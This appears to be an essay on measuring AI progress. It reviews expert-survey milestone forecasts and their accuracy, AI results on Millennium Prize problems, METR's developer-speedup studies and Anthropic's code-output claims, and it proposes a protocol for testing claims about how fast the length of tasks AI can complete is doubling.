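| Forecast date | Reached by early 2023 | Not reached by early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Championship poker; sorting very long lists | Angry Birds; StarCraft; folding laundry |
| 2023–2026 | Factual questions; open-ended questions; questions with no definite answer; transcribing speech; simple Python code; grouping unfamiliar images; explaining moves in games | High-school history essay; translating like a fluent amateur; translating speech learned from subtitled films; reading aloud like a voice actor; phone banking; recognising an object from one picture; any LEGO set; all Atari games; learning Atari games in 20 minutes |
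| 2027–2034 | Video of a scene from a new angle | Top 40 song; imitation Taylor Swift song; 5 km race on two legs; new computer game in ten minutes; physical laws of a virtual world; new language from one bilingual text; Go with as little practice as a human |
| 2049–2059 | None | Bestselling novel; Putnam mathematics competition; theorems for top mathematics journals |

Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine successes by then. That is more than the number of tasks whose forecast date had passed, because the estimate also counts the chance that other tasks would succeed early. For example, ten tasks with a 30% chance each add about three expected successes.

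He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than that. When he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they seem to have known something about which tasks would come first.

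The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which had mostly new respondents, were much worse. Alexander, using a slightly stricter count, found that AI had reached nine of the tasks by early 2023, all before the new forecast dates. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would reach championship level at poker in 2027, although an AI system had done so in 2019.

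Alexander suspects that many respondents estimate how far away a task of that kind ought to be, regardless of the year in which they are asked. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If he is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck, and the forecasts would be weak evidence about the speed of AI. The list of tasks could still be useful, since it stays fixed whatever people predict.

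### Counting the list in late 2026

By December 2026, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks had passed. By a strict count, about 14 tasks had been reached. These are Levermore's ten plus the school essay, amateur-level translation, reading aloud and the Putnam competition. The first three are now routine for commercial systems. The Putnam is included because an OpenAI model solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September, and a company with such a model could surely build one that matches the best undergraduates.

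A generous grader could count more tasks, because "feasible" includes things that a laboratory could do but has not done. That might cover all 26 tasks that require neither a robot nor learning a game from unusually little practice. The total is therefore between 14 and 26, compared with a forecast of 21, so whether the researchers were too optimistic or too cautious depends on the grader.

The results are clearer for individual tasks. AI reached the Putnam competition milestone more than twenty years before its forecast date of 2050. The Angry Birds milestone was already more than three years overdue in 2023.

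Alexander's essay shows that even the forecast can be ambiguous. He says the researchers got it exactly right because they predicted 2023, but Grace and colleagues give 2026 for the same task in the same survey. They asked half the respondents for the year in which a task would have a given chance of being achieved, and the other half for the chance that it would be achieved by a given year. The second wording tends to produce later dates. Alexander used the first group's answers, while the published date combines both groups' answers.

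Lists of milestones, like benchmarks, also follow the AI systems of their day. Grace and colleagues developed their list of 32 tasks through interviews with machine learning researchers, and eight of the tasks involve games, which were a major research interest in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and added seven tasks, including fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw and building a website that takes payments. Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, so a list with fewer games would have made progress look faster.

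### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems. It chose them for their importance and difficulty, without AI in mind. The list is public and short, so nobody can leave out the unsolved problems without being noticed.

The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman solved the first, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. The second was solved in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof by an internal model, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. The fluid in the proof is under an outside force. Quanta Magazine explains that the Millennium version of the problem allows such a force if it is smooth, so the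 wording fixed in 2000 settles whether the proof can use one.

The 2023 survey also included this milestone. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind within 27 years, and it took less than three. However, the survey's wording requires a solution "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen the work. Checking the proof by computer can't settle whether it meets that condition.

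The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is also on the Millennium list. It is the claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove it in August 2026, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no nearer to a solution. An AI-assisted proof followed in November.

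These results are strong evidence that AI has passed a certain level in mathematics. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had found them, even though leading mathematicians had tried for decades.

Milestones fixed in advance still give no growth rate. Solving a problem shows that a system's ability is at least as great as the problem's difficulty, but calculating a rate requires knowing how far apart two levels of ability are and how long it took to get from one to the other. No one knows how much harder the Riemann hypothesis is than the Navier–Stokes problem, or how close the models of 2025 were to solving either.

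The dates of the solutions do not give a reliable rate. About 23 years passed between the first and second solutions, and about two months between the second and third. If each gap shrank by the same factor, the next solution would have come about half a day after the Riemann hypothesis was solved, which is absurd. The August result gives no rate either, because the percentage of zeros proved to lie on the line does not measure the distance to a full proof. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros, in the statistical sense mathematicians use, would leave room for exceptions.

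Reporting every result, including failures, on a larger set of problems comes closer to measuring progress. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. If researchers gave the same 67 problems to new systems each year, starting from the same known solutions, the yearly results could fall as well as rise.

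### METR's studies of developers

Tests and famous problems both differ somewhat from ordinary work. METR measured the effect of AI on real work more directly. Experienced programmers who maintain open-source software listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and compared how long the tasks took with and without it.

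In METR's first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither of the second study's results alone rules out that AI made no difference.

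The developers' results changed in the same direction as the benchmarks. Between February and November 2025, the longest time horizon rose about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to Claude Opus 4.5's. The time developers took on a task with AI, relative to the time without it, fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a 1.45-fold improvement. One METR researcher had guessed that each doubling of the horizon might speed up long tasks by a factor of 1.2, which would give about 1.5 over 2.3 doublings. The agreement is encouraging, but the 0.82 figure comes from only ten people, and its confidence interval is also consistent with much smaller or larger gains.

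METR considers the new study unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken.

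This kind of selection can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them, so the true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of those four from the study, AI speeds up two of the remaining eight, and the measured saving is 12.5%. A year later, AI halves the time for six of the ten, so the true saving rises to 30%. But if the developer now withholds five of those six, AI speeds up one of the remaining five, and the measured saving falls to 10%.

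### Anthropic's code

AI companies can avoid this problem by counting what their staff produce, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside companies. As evidence, it reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

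Research output may not grow as much as the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the figure would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. Every economic model he tried gave at least a twofold increase in a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The result depends on what the extra code is for. If a piece of research always needs the same amount of code, eight times the code means eight times the research. The gain could be far smaller if engineers now write programs that weren't worth writing before.

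According to the blog Tokenfeed, Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Such estimates also call for caution because METR's first study found that developers judged their own speed-ups poorly.

The share of code that Claude writes is even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder covered the same June report, but one headline gave 80% and the other over 90%. This sounds like a minor difference. However, if engineers still write as much code by hand as they used to, then

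total output = handwritten code / (1 − Claude's share)

and a share of 80% means five times the old output, while 90% means ten times.

The reported gains differ widely.

| Measure | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of new developers in METR's second study | 1.04 times |
| Speed of returning developers in METR's second study | 1.2 times |
| Researchers' output at Anthropic, by Kwa's calculation | more than 2 times |
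| Productivity, by Anthropic employees' own estimate | 4 times |
| Code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

Part of the spread is real, because the later figures come from better AI systems and from people who know those systems well. But these rows don't support a fitted curve, because they measure different things, from the time a task takes to the amount of code merged. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

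Outsiders can check Epoch AI's analysis of the public code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Epoch had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This supports the upward direction of the benchmark trends, but the size of the gain depends on the models' estimates, which could be too high if AI-written code is longer than necessary.

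### A protocol for the next trend claim

For an advance test, the person making the claim should fix the scale, the curve and the result that would count as failure, as well as the milestones. Forecasters have sometimes done most of this. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counts as a miss.

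Suppose someone claims in January 2027 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, and a sceptic thinks the doubling time is closer to seven. They could settle the disagreement as follows.

An independent group writes a new set of software tasks, times people on all of them and keeps the tasks private. The tasks take people from a few minutes to about 320 hours, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length. The group names the companies whose systems it will test and publishes every result. Only reviewers who have not seen the AI results may remove a faulty task.

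The scale is the 80% time horizon, calculated with the same slope for every system. The claim is about task length, so neither side may later present the result as a rate of growth in capability.

The best system at the start has a time horizon of three hours, close to the 3 hours 6 minutes that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives for Claude Mythos Preview. The claimant predicts that this horizon will double every four months, and the sceptic predicts every seven.

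Measurements of this kind are often uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction, so the two forecasts must be at least two doublings apart for a result to distinguish between them. After m months they differ by m/4 − m/7 doublings, which reaches two when m is about 19, so the test falls in August 2028.

| Curve | 80% horizon in August 2028 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 20 hours |
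| Doubling every 4 months | 80 hours |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | about 210 hours |

The claimant agrees in advance that a horizon below 40 hours or above 160 hours will count as failure. The lower limit is halfway between the two forecasts on a log axis. A horizon above the upper limit would suggest that the doubling time is getting shorter, which is a different claim.

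Before August 2028, a company might withhold its best system, or the tasks might leak. The two sides should agree beforehand that either event would void the test, since otherwise each will be tempted to claim the result. The greatest obstacle is probably cost. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours would require 9,600 hours of skilled work, or $960,000 at $100 an hour.
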